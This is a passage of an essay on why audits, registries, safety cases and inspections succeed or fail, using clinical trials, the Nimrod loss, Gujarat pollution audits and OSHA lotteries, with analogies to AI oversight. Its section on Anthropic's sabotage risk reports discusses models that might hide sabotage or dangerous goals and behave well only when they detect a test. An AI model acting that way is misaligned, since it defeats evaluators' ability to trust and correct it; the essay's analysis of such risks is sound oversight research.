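Flexible reporting may not explain most of the earlier successes, because much else had changed. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. Researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects, and standards for running and reporting trials had become stricter. Kaplan and Irvin made some other explanations less likely by showing that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to report a benefit. But a large trial takes years, so researchers who published one in 2001 must have written their plan before the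 registry existed. And because the earlier trials had no public plans, the comparison cannot show that any of the 17 successes came from a switched outcome.

A larger comparison found little evidence that registered trials were less likely to report positive results. Ayodele Odutayo and colleagues, in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (2017), looked at more than 1,100 trials published in a single month of 2012, about half of them registered. This design avoids the problem of comparing different decades, although researchers who register may differ from those who do not. The heart trials are consistent with a large effect of registration, but they cannot establish one because there are too few of them and other changes in cardiology could help explain their results.

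### Switched outcomes and the journals' replies

Comparing each trial's plan with its published paper gives more direct evidence. An-Wen Chan and colleagues did this for 102 trials in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), using plans obtained from Danish ethics committees before registration was common. In 62% of cases, the trial's researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

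Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said they had not, although the documents clearly showed that they had. Some may have forgotten or understood the question differently. An inspector who had only the questionnaire would have needed the earlier document to discover that those 42 answers were wrong.

Ben Goldacre, one of the researchers behind the 2020 compliance study, led a team that tried to make such checks routine. Their project, COMPare, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over several weeks in late 2015 against the plan or registry entry written beforehand. Whenever the outcomes did not match, the team sent the journal a correction letter. Goldacre and colleagues reported in 2019 that 58 of the 67 trials needed one. The average paper correctly reported 76% of its planned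 primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying that they were new.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published letters, but its editors warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate measure of a trial's quality. They objected that registry entries can be out of date and leave out details that appear in the protocol, the complete plan of the trial. They also pointed out that some original plans are poor and that changing them improves the research.

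These are reasonable objections to a careless reading of the project's numbers. A mismatch is a reason to ask for an explanation, which may be innocent. But COMPare accepted that researchers might depart from a bad plan and asked only that they tell readers, which the journals' own reporting guidelines already required. Most of the 58 papers could have met this standard with a sentence or two. The editors also had a reputation to protect, because they were judging complaints about papers they had reviewed and accepted.

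The results that sponsors submit at the end of a trial also contain discrepancies. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry results with papers published in prominent journals in 2016 and early 2017. The papers covered phase 3 trials, the large late-stage tests that usually come before approval. In 74% of cases, at least one result differed. When the registry and the paper give different figures for the same thing, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which one, or whether the error matters to a patient.

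### Late registration and vague entries

A dated plan is useful only if researchers wrote it early and clearly enough to be held to it, and often they have not. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues, in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), checked 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 had a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended. Of the rest, 89 were not registered, 45 were registered after the trial ended, 39 were registered with a missing or unclear primary outcome, and three were registered both late and unclearly.

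Even among the 147 trials with good registrations, 46 were published with a different primary outcome from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Honest mistakes and sensible improvements should favour significant results only about half the time, so this pattern is hard to explain unless some researchers picked the outcomes that looked best.

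If researchers register a trial after it ends, the entry may be accurate, but it no longer commits them to anything, much like an approval written up after an accident. Medical journals tried to stop this by refusing to publish trials that began enrolling patients after July 2005 unless the researchers had registered them first. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, a 2026 paper, reports that up to 16–18% of trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, were still registered late between 2019 and 2022. Many of these may have missed the deadline by only weeks, before anyone had seen a result, so lateness by itself is weak evidence of cheating. The registry records the date of each registration, so readers can judge the delay for themselves.

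Vague registry entries are hard to check. If a sponsor registers "improvement in heart health", a later paper could report blood pressure, exercise tolerance or hospital visits, at three months or three years, without contradicting the entry. A company's promise of "appropriate human review" for an AI agent's actions has the same defect. Even a log full of two-second approvals would be consistent with it. Recording the date of such a promise doesn't make it checkable unless the promise also says who will review which actions and what counts as a review.

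### Missing entries and false ones

A registry also doesn't protect against a sponsor that keeps to its plan but invents the data. If the sponsor registers deaths within two years as its main outcome and then reports a made-up number of such deaths, the paper will still match the plan.

To catch false data, somebody has to examine the records underneath a trial's summary. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 trials submitted there and reported his findings in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). Where he had a spreadsheet of each patient's data, he judged that 67 of 153 trials (44%) contained false data. Signs included blocks of numbers copied from one set of patients to another. Where he had only the manuscript, he found false data in 6 of 373 trials (2%).

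The gap exaggerates how much a spreadsheet helps detection, because the journal was more likely to ask for one when it already had reason to worry. Carlisle was also relying on his own judgement, and some of the researchers might have had an explanation. But selection alone is unlikely to account for a difference of more than twentyfold. The spreadsheets came from the same researchers who wrote the manuscripts, so detail can make fabrication easier to detect even without an independent source. Inventing hundreds of patients who differ from one another in believable ways takes much more skill than inventing one average. The same should hold for an oversight log. Producing a month of plausible questions, corrections and refusals takes a forger much more effort than writing "approved", although AI has made that sort of forgery much easier than it was when Carlisle did his work.

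Missing entries are easier to find, but only once a trial is registered. Anyone can then use its completion date to calculate when results are due and check whether they have been posted. If the sponsor never registers the trial, the public cannot tell that its results are missing. This may partly explain why only one of the first 58 pre-notices concerned a missing registration. The FDA can sometimes find unregistered trials through companies' confidential applications, but outside trackers cannot.

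As with unregistered trials, outsiders have no list of the entries that an AI company's approval log should contain. A customer could check for missing entries by counting the changes that the company's agent made to the customer's software. If the customer counted 10,000 changes and the log has 9,000 approvals, at least 1,000 changes went through without a recorded approval, and the company has to explain them. If the log has all 10,000, the customer knows that no approvals are missing, but not whether anybody read the code.

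## Safety cases: when the author believes an unsound document

A drug company that switches a trial's main outcome usually knows that it has done so, and a large enough expected penalty could deter it. A penalty is much less effective against a company that sincerely believes, for bad reasons, that its system is safe. British engineers and judges have studied this problem for decades, because Britain requires operators of many kinds of dangerous equipment to write down why they think it is safe.

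A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Unlike a log, which lists events and leaves the reader to interpret them, a safety case commits its author to a conclusion and gives reasons for it, so a reader can dispute the reasoning even if every fact is correct.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an aircraft's fuel pipes share a compartment with a duct carrying very hot air. The builder claims that a fire there will not destroy the aircraft. The argument is that a disaster would need three failures: fuel must leak, the duct must ignite it, and the fire must burn until the structure gives way. The evidence might include leak records, inspections of the duct's insulation, and tests of the fire extinguishers.

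If each failure has a 1% chance in a given year and the three are independent, the chance of a disaster is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But age could loosen the fuel seals and wear out the insulation in the same aircraft. If every leak came with damaged insulation, the chance of a disaster would be 0.01 × 0.01, a hundred times higher. Each 1% figure would still be right, but the builder would have been wrong to multiply all three, and an inspector who checked only the evidence would miss that mistake.

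Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A full case can be very long, so its author also writes a summary, called the safety case report. Under a 2007 procedure from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), work on the case begins while a project is still a concept, so that the case can influence the design.

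The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the safety case or pays for it, and a regulator or customer decides whether to accept it.

### Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, traced the first explosion partly to a failure of paperwork. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The platform recorded such work on written permits, but the night shift did not learn from them that the valve was missing and started the pump. Cullen found that workers routinely departed from the permit procedure.

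Checks on the platform had also done little good. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* reports that the firefighting pumps were on manual control and that staff could not reach the controls to start them. An audit five years earlier had warned about this. A government inspector had visited the month before the disaster, and Cullen judged the official inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

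British law had mostly specified what equipment offshore operators must install, and inspectors had checked that it was there. No list of equipment could cover all the ways pumps, permits and shift changes might combine to cause an accident on a particular platform. Cullen therefore recommended in 1990 that each operator analyse its own installation and defend the result to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to have an accepted safety case to run a platform.

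This is close to Shavell's point that companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do. Cullen's reform put that knowledge to use before an accident, but it also left judging the danger to the party that would lose the most money if the answer was "too dangerous".

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British maritime patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Two warnings went off within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. About six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct, in a bay the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

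The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005 to look for the type of danger that caused the loss. Haddon-Cave's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It listed the aircraft's hazards and was supposed to assess each one, but left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One hazard, H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, BAE had recommended only "further work".

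At meetings in 2004, BAE handed its work over to the MOD team responsible for the Nimrod. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, attended as the independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the MOD and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not tell the MOD how many hazards it had left open. The MOD team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

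In the third phase, the MOD team assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". That November, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". The people who flew and repaired the aircraft might have objected to the rating, but they had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

The inspection after the crash exposed the bad record very well. Documents and witnesses were still available, although most of the wreckage had disappeared. Haddon-Cave traced the design flaws to changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, established who had read what, and criticised ten people for their individual roles. An inquiry with two years, government backing and help from NASA and the US military can bring d, the detection probability, close to 1.

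Much of this effort went into discovering what a careful reader of BAE's reports could have found in 2004. The reports left many hazards open. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. Accident investigators tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was, but his conclusion is plausible because BAE's engineers had already listed the relevant hazard.

### Lying, carelessness and belief

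The Nimrod's safety case failed in three ways that a penalty would affect very differently.

BAE's silence about the open hazards was close to lying. The managers who kept quiet knew about the hazards when their customer did not, and could have weighed the cost of finishing the work against the chance of exposure. The inequality for false records describes this choice well. A heavier penalty, or a customer known for reading reports, would have made silence less attractive. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE later apologised and accepted "full responsibility" for what it called failings in applying its internal processes. That wording does not mention deliberate concealment.

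QinetiQ's sign-off was careless. Its staff had no obvious reason to want a false result, but they knew they had not read the reports. A penalty can discourage people from signing reports they haven't read. Suppose the law set a £50,000 fine for doing so, and officials questioned one signatory in ten closely enough to catch any who hadn't read the report. The expected fine for signing a report unread would be £5,000, which would persuade many people to spend a few days reading. A similar penalty could persuade reviewers to read an AI agent's code before approving it. But a fine can't do much about a signatory who reads every page and lacks the expertise to see why H73 matters, even if it might make them spend longer reading.

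Many of those involved also sincerely believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophic fire somewhere in the fleet had been 9.5%, the fleet would have had a 5% chance of going 30 years without one (0.905^30 is about 0.05), so the record could not rule out a yearly risk of nearly one in ten. It was even weaker evidence about the Nimrod of 2004, because BAE had added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling only in about 1989, and the RAF had started using the ageing aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s.

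A penalty has little effect on this sort of belief because people respond to the risk they think they face. Suppose the true chance of a fatal fire is 1% a year, an inquiry would certainly follow a fire and have a 90% chance of exposing the bad safety case, and the penalty would be £100 million. The expected penalty is £900,000 a year. The whole Nimrod safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, so a manager who knew the true risk would pay for a better one.

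A manager who believes the chance of a fire is one in 100,000 would put the expected penalty at £900. Raising the penalty to £1 billion would increase that to only £9,000. Even £900 is too high, because a manager who thinks the safety case is sound will expect an inspector to agree, and so will assume that d is close to zero.

Penalties can still help indirectly, because a company that doubts its own judgement may pay outsiders to find its mistakes before a court does. But people who already think an aircraft is safe see no reason to doubt their judgement.

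Honest belief is also hard to tell from dishonesty, because people find it easier to believe what suits them. The MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while the Nimrod team worked on the case. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave quotes a former senior officer who recalled that by 2004 getting ahead as an officer required being "on top of your budget". Someone who would have to ground a fleet if hazard H73 proved serious has a strong motive to believe a rating of "Tolerable". Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, called one result the "apologetic safety case", in which the author explains away a known fault because redesigning the system would cost too much.

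California's ban on false statements gives companies little reason to question a safety case they believe, because its good-faith exception would probably cover a sincere author whose argument looks credible.

### Why safety paperwork drifts from safety

Researchers have found the same pattern in other cases, though the Nimrod may have been an unusually bad one. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that reassure people without justification. They worked from historical examples, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

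Arithmetic shows when an activity is blind in this way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe system always passes a review. If a dangerous system would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1.1%. If a dangerous system would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 9.1%. If a dangerous system would always pass, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how many hours the review took or how many pages it produced. QinetiQ's sign-off was of this last kind, because someone who has not opened a report is as likely to approve a bad one as a good one.

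Organisations may keep up such activities to convince others that they are doing enough about safety. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes safety work, such as meetings, forms and audits, from the safety of work, which means that people do not get hurt. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance for regulators, customers and a company's own staff, who will not let the company operate unless they are convinced it is doing enough.

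This model is theoretical, and Rae and Provan do not test it against accident figures, but it explains how paperwork can grow without anyone intending to deceive. The staff who produce it are doing what their organisation needs, and they may reasonably feel they are working on safety. An AI company that counts its logged approvals and reports the total to its board would fit the model.

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 reports on major accidents for passages where investigators described what an earlier audit could have done but did not. They sorted these into nine types of failure. Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, or let known problems get worse. Others were unclear about the audit's purpose, or focused on paperwork and overlooked critical hazards. Some audits failed "silently", meaning the auditors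 missed the danger while praising the company.

These results do not show that audits are useless, because all 44 reports concern accidents and the sample leaves out any audit that prevented one. If auditors praise nine companies in ten, most companies that later have an accident will have been praised, even if audits have prevented many other accidents. The investigators also knew the outcome of each case, which made it easier to say what an auditor should have noticed.

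Still, individual cases suggest more frequent audits would not always help. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Safety Lore No 13* describes a chemical site that had one outside audit and six audits of its own between 2007 and a serious incident. None of the seven found and fixed the site's long-standing safety problems, though some of the internal audits lasted five times as long as the outside one. In the inequality's terms, the company had raised a, the chance of inspection, while d stayed low.

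Other auditors find the problem but nobody acts on it, much as the Ecuadorian tax authority told companies about false figures and then usually did nothing. Federal auditors had called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on trains before a 2016 train crash in New Jersey killed one person and injured 114. HSM reports that this equipment was not available when the crash happened.

Hutchinson has also examined 327 corrective actions that came out of audits. In an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work about whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends," and discussed how weakly audits were connected to physical improvements in safety.

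Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and ignore the substance. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had made the same complaint about railways to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in London, which killed 31 people. He said auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Illinois's auditors could develop the same habit after 2028, because checking whether an AI company complies with its own framework is much easier than judging whether the framework is any good.

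### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper that the format of safety cases is partly at fault. An author who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and interpret ambiguous evidence as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. The British military definition that Haddon-Cave quotes requires a "compelling" case that the system is safe, so the author has to argue for one side, much as a barrister might.

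Leveson preferred traditional hazard analysis, in which engineers start from the opposite assumption, that the system will cause harm, and search for the ways it could. Someone arguing that the Nimrod was safe might collect 30 years of flight records, while someone trying to show how it could burn would ask how fuel could reach the duct, and would soon find the leaks of the 1970s and 1980s and the pipes at 400 degrees.

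The Nimrod fits this criticism only partly. BAE's engineers had at least begun to look for danger, since they listed the fire as hazard H73. Confirmation bias better explains what happened next, when people who already thought the aircraft was safe had to decide how much the open hazards mattered.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism but say better practice can address it. Haddon-Cave, a leading critic of bad safety cases, still called safety cases "invaluable". The Review recommended that the MOD rename them "risk cases", write them in-house, and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, suggested that authors argue "the risks are controlled" and say where more work is needed. The MAA, the military aviation regulator set up after the crash, now teaches these lessons. Its manual on safety cases for air systems, *MASSC Issue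 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod and on Kelly's work.

A new name will not change much by itself, but authors can also be required to write down their doubts. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists, have proposed that authors record "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might fail, and the answer to each. For the Nimrod, one defeater might have been that the refuelling equipment was newer than most of the flight records. A reviewer could then see whether anyone had answered it. But authors can list only the doubts that occur to them, and may prefer the ones they can easily answer.

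Defenders also rely on adversarial review, in which somebody other than the author tries to break the argument. Kelly observed that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can challenge one. Review by outsiders helps most when they do not share the author's assumptions. Suppose there is a 40% chance that everybody in an industry shares a mistaken belief that hides the flaw. Otherwise, each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of missing it. One reviewer then misses the flaw with probability

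0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

Three reviewers all miss it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3³, or about 42%, and adding reviewers cannot bring this below 40%. Three organisations looked at the Nimrod's safety case, and the assumption that the aircraft was safe was widespread among them. A fourth such organisation would probably have added little, but a mechanic who had cleaned up fuel leaks might have added a lot.

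The strongest reply is that a regulator can refuse permission. An offshore operator must get its case accepted before it runs the platform, so the regulator reads every case without waiting for harm. That removes h and a from the inequality. F becomes the revenue the operator loses while the platform is idle, which can be far more than a fine. Requiring permission also works on sincere authors, because it does not depend on guilt or fear. If the regulator rejects the argument, the platform stays shut, however strongly the operator believes the argument.

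Requiring approval improves safety only to the extent that the approver reads the documents carefully. The MOD could have refused BAE's work, but it accepted reports that its own team had not read carefully. The problem arose partly because the MOD was judging the safety of aircraft it needed in Afghanistan, so Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority. British railways also had a safety case regime, and it did not prevent the Ladbroke Grove crash.

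### How little is known about results

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson found that most writing on the subject consisted of opinions or instructions for producing a safety case. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced safety cases offshore, and they may be partly responsible. But the same reforms brought a new regulator, and operators also improved their emergency shelters and shut-off valves.

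Disasters are also so rare that a long period without one doesn't prove much. If such a disaster would otherwise have happened about once every 25 years, the chance of going 34 years without one by luck alone is about e^(−34/25), or 26%. Researchers could study minor leaks and injuries, which are much more common, but a platform with few slipping accidents can still blow up.

Arguments for safety cases rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and on the judgement of experienced people, while arguments against them rest largely on disasters, a sample that contains only failures. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a safety case can make people more confident without making anything safer when a reader accepts it without examining it.

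### Safety cases for AI models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report close to a safety case in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's deployed models might act autonomously and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe by doing so. They put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company described the report as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. A forum post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, said this was the first time a model developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model.

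The report covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Its argument relied largely on the claims that the models had no consistent dangerous goals and that they lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. As with the fire in the compartment, a disaster would require several failures at once, but those failures may not be independent. A model that was much better at hiding sabotage might also be better at hiding dangerous goals, so a mistake about its abilities could undermine both claims.

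Anthropic had a group of its own staff review the report, along with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on the same day as the report. METR saw drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as other internal materials, and agreed with the report's overall assessment.

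Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version it received on 3 March, again without redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR also described Anthropic's redactions, which gives the public some protection against a company that hides the weak parts of its case by calling them confidential.

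METR was more critical of another argument, in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, about the danger that Anthropic's models might automate AI research and so contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it could do all of the research itself. Checking individual facts would not have revealed this gap, because Anthropic left the possibility out.

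METR also doubted Anthropic's survey evidence, and pointed to research showing how hard it is to get accurate judgements from surveys of this kind. A METR trial from 2025 shows how wrong such answers can be. Sixteen experienced programmers used AI tools on some tasks and not on others. Afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the programmers misjudged their own work, and they had no reason to lie about it.

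In these reviews, METR read the documents, tested the reasoning and published its disagreements without waiting for an accident. Nobody did this for the Nimrod. Anthropic was also willing to revise. METR prepared one review of the automated-research section as it stood in late April and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR could check whether the evidence supported the conclusions more easily than whether the evidence was complete, because Anthropic supplied both the unredacted reports and the supporting materials. If a company reports that its monitoring covers all internal use of a model, an outsider can test that only with records the company controls. Reviewers could verify the claim only if they could choose which records to examine and compare them with evidence from another source.

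Some of the evidence may also suffer from probative blindness. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a developer could truthfully report that a model did not attempt sabotage in a test when it behaved well only because it detected the test. A reviewer who can read the results but not design new tests cannot easily rule this out.

METR had no power to stop a deployment, either. The pilot report concerned models that Anthropic had already deployed, and a critical review could have embarrassed the company but not forced it to withdraw a model. Anthropic also invited the review voluntarily, and a less confident company could have decided not to. An offshore operator can't decline a review or carry on regardless of its findings.

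Military safety cases also often described aircraft as originally designed decades earlier and ignored how they had aged. AI develops so quickly that a safety case can become outdated within months. On 8 May 2026, METR published its reviews of the automated-research section of a report dated February. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR noted that it did not apply to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

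## Who inspects, and how cases are chosen

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at Anthropic's invitation. Companies usually have even more power over outside auditors, because they choose them, pay them and decide whether to rehire them. Such an auditor can inspect every year, rather than only after an accident, and still leave the detection probability close to zero. Experiments on polluting factories, importers and dangerous workplaces show what changes when someone other than the company chooses the inspector, or when firms are selected for inspection at random.

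### Gujarat: who hires the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme covering mid-sized polluters, each factory hired a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

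Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless and hardly looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change the terms (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly assigned 233 to the new terms and left the other 240 under the old system.

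For two years, each treatment factory had to accept an auditor the researchers had chosen at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

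Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some control factories, without warning the auditors there. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors in the control group put 73% of factories just under the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and 7% above it. The repeat measurements put 19% just under the limit and 59% above it. Inventing a figure slightly below the limit makes sense because it takes no effort and is unlikely to attract attention.

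The new terms reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Auditors in the treatment group still reported 39% of factories as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new terms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Factories in both the treatment and control groups knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day. This might explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and those from the surprise visits, but not why auditors reported more violations at treatment factories. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at factories it had been assigned to than at factories that had hired it, so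 the scheme didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had the factories' emissions measured independently. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control factories account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

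The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest factories cleaned up. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened to close, or cut off power to, fewer than 10% of factories that exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of those at over ten times the limit. Better auditing raised the detection probability, d, for all factories, but changed conduct mostly where the sanction, F, was also large.

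Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. The parts may well depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without auditing more accurately, and if factories still hire the auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks. The best evidence on a single part comes from the start of the accuracy bonus, when reported pollution in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, though something else could have changed at the same time.

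AI developers in Illinois will also choose their own auditors, and can switch after a year. Although the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, the scheme looks more like the control group in the Gujarat experiment than the treatment group.

### Norway: the same form, filled in by different people

Many AI rules let companies assess themselves instead of requiring an outside auditor. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, measured how much a regulator can miss when firms report on themselves. Norway's environmental agency had a list of about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia, some of which were likely to contain hazardous substances. The agency grouped the firms by type, size and potential harm, then chose firms at random within each group. An official visited some of them and filled in a form about their compliance,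 while others filled in the form themselves.

The agency found at least one violation in 54% of the 114 visits, but in only 30% of the 420 self-audits. Because firms were chosen for visits at random, the true share of violators should have been about the same in both groups, so the self-audits missed roughly 44% of the violators that visits would have caught.

Some of these firms may not have been lying, since a firm that doesn't know about a rule can't report breaking it. And 30% of the firms submitted a form that exposed a violation. They may have felt safe doing so because the agency usually responds to a first violation with a warning.

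The leniency that makes firms willing to confess may also weaken deterrence. The agency sent some firms a letter announcing more audits, and later found violations at 41% of them, compared with 33% of firms that got no letter. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the letter deterred violations. Telle suggests that firms that expect a warning first have little reason to comply until somebody catches them.

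Actual audits did better. Compared with firms that had not been audited, violations were 28 percentage points less common the year after a visit and 12 points less common after a self-audit. Most of the later checks were self-audits too, so some firms may only have become better at filling in the form.

### California: inspection by lottery

The effect of inspections is hard to measure when accidents trigger them. Injuries usually fall after a sudden spike, so an inspection after a bad year may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

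California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by selecting some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not selected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business.

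Levine and his colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims because they did not trust employers' own injury logs. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous just as it becomes safer. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator fined a few very large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by plants of that size then more than doubled. If inspections of AI companies' logs worked, recorded failures would probably rise at first too.

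In the California comparison, the researchers didn't know exactly which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to choose similar workplaces as a control group. The US Department of Labor rated their causal evidence "moderate" for this reason.

A later study used truly random selection. The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), listed workplaces with high injury rates, and its software chose among them at random when a local office could not visit them all. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

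The preplanned analysis gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that being drawn in the lottery reduced serious injuries by 3%, just short of statistical significance. About a fifth of the workplaces drawn were never inspected, and about a quarter of those not drawn were inspected within the next three years. This made the two groups more alike, so an inspection probably prevents more than 3% of serious injuries, but the 9% estimate is less certain than it looks.

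The two studies show that inspectors can improve the places they visit. Neither measures how the threat of inspection affects firms that no inspector visits, so they don't show whether it keeps those firms honest.

### By lot, by predicted risk or after an accident

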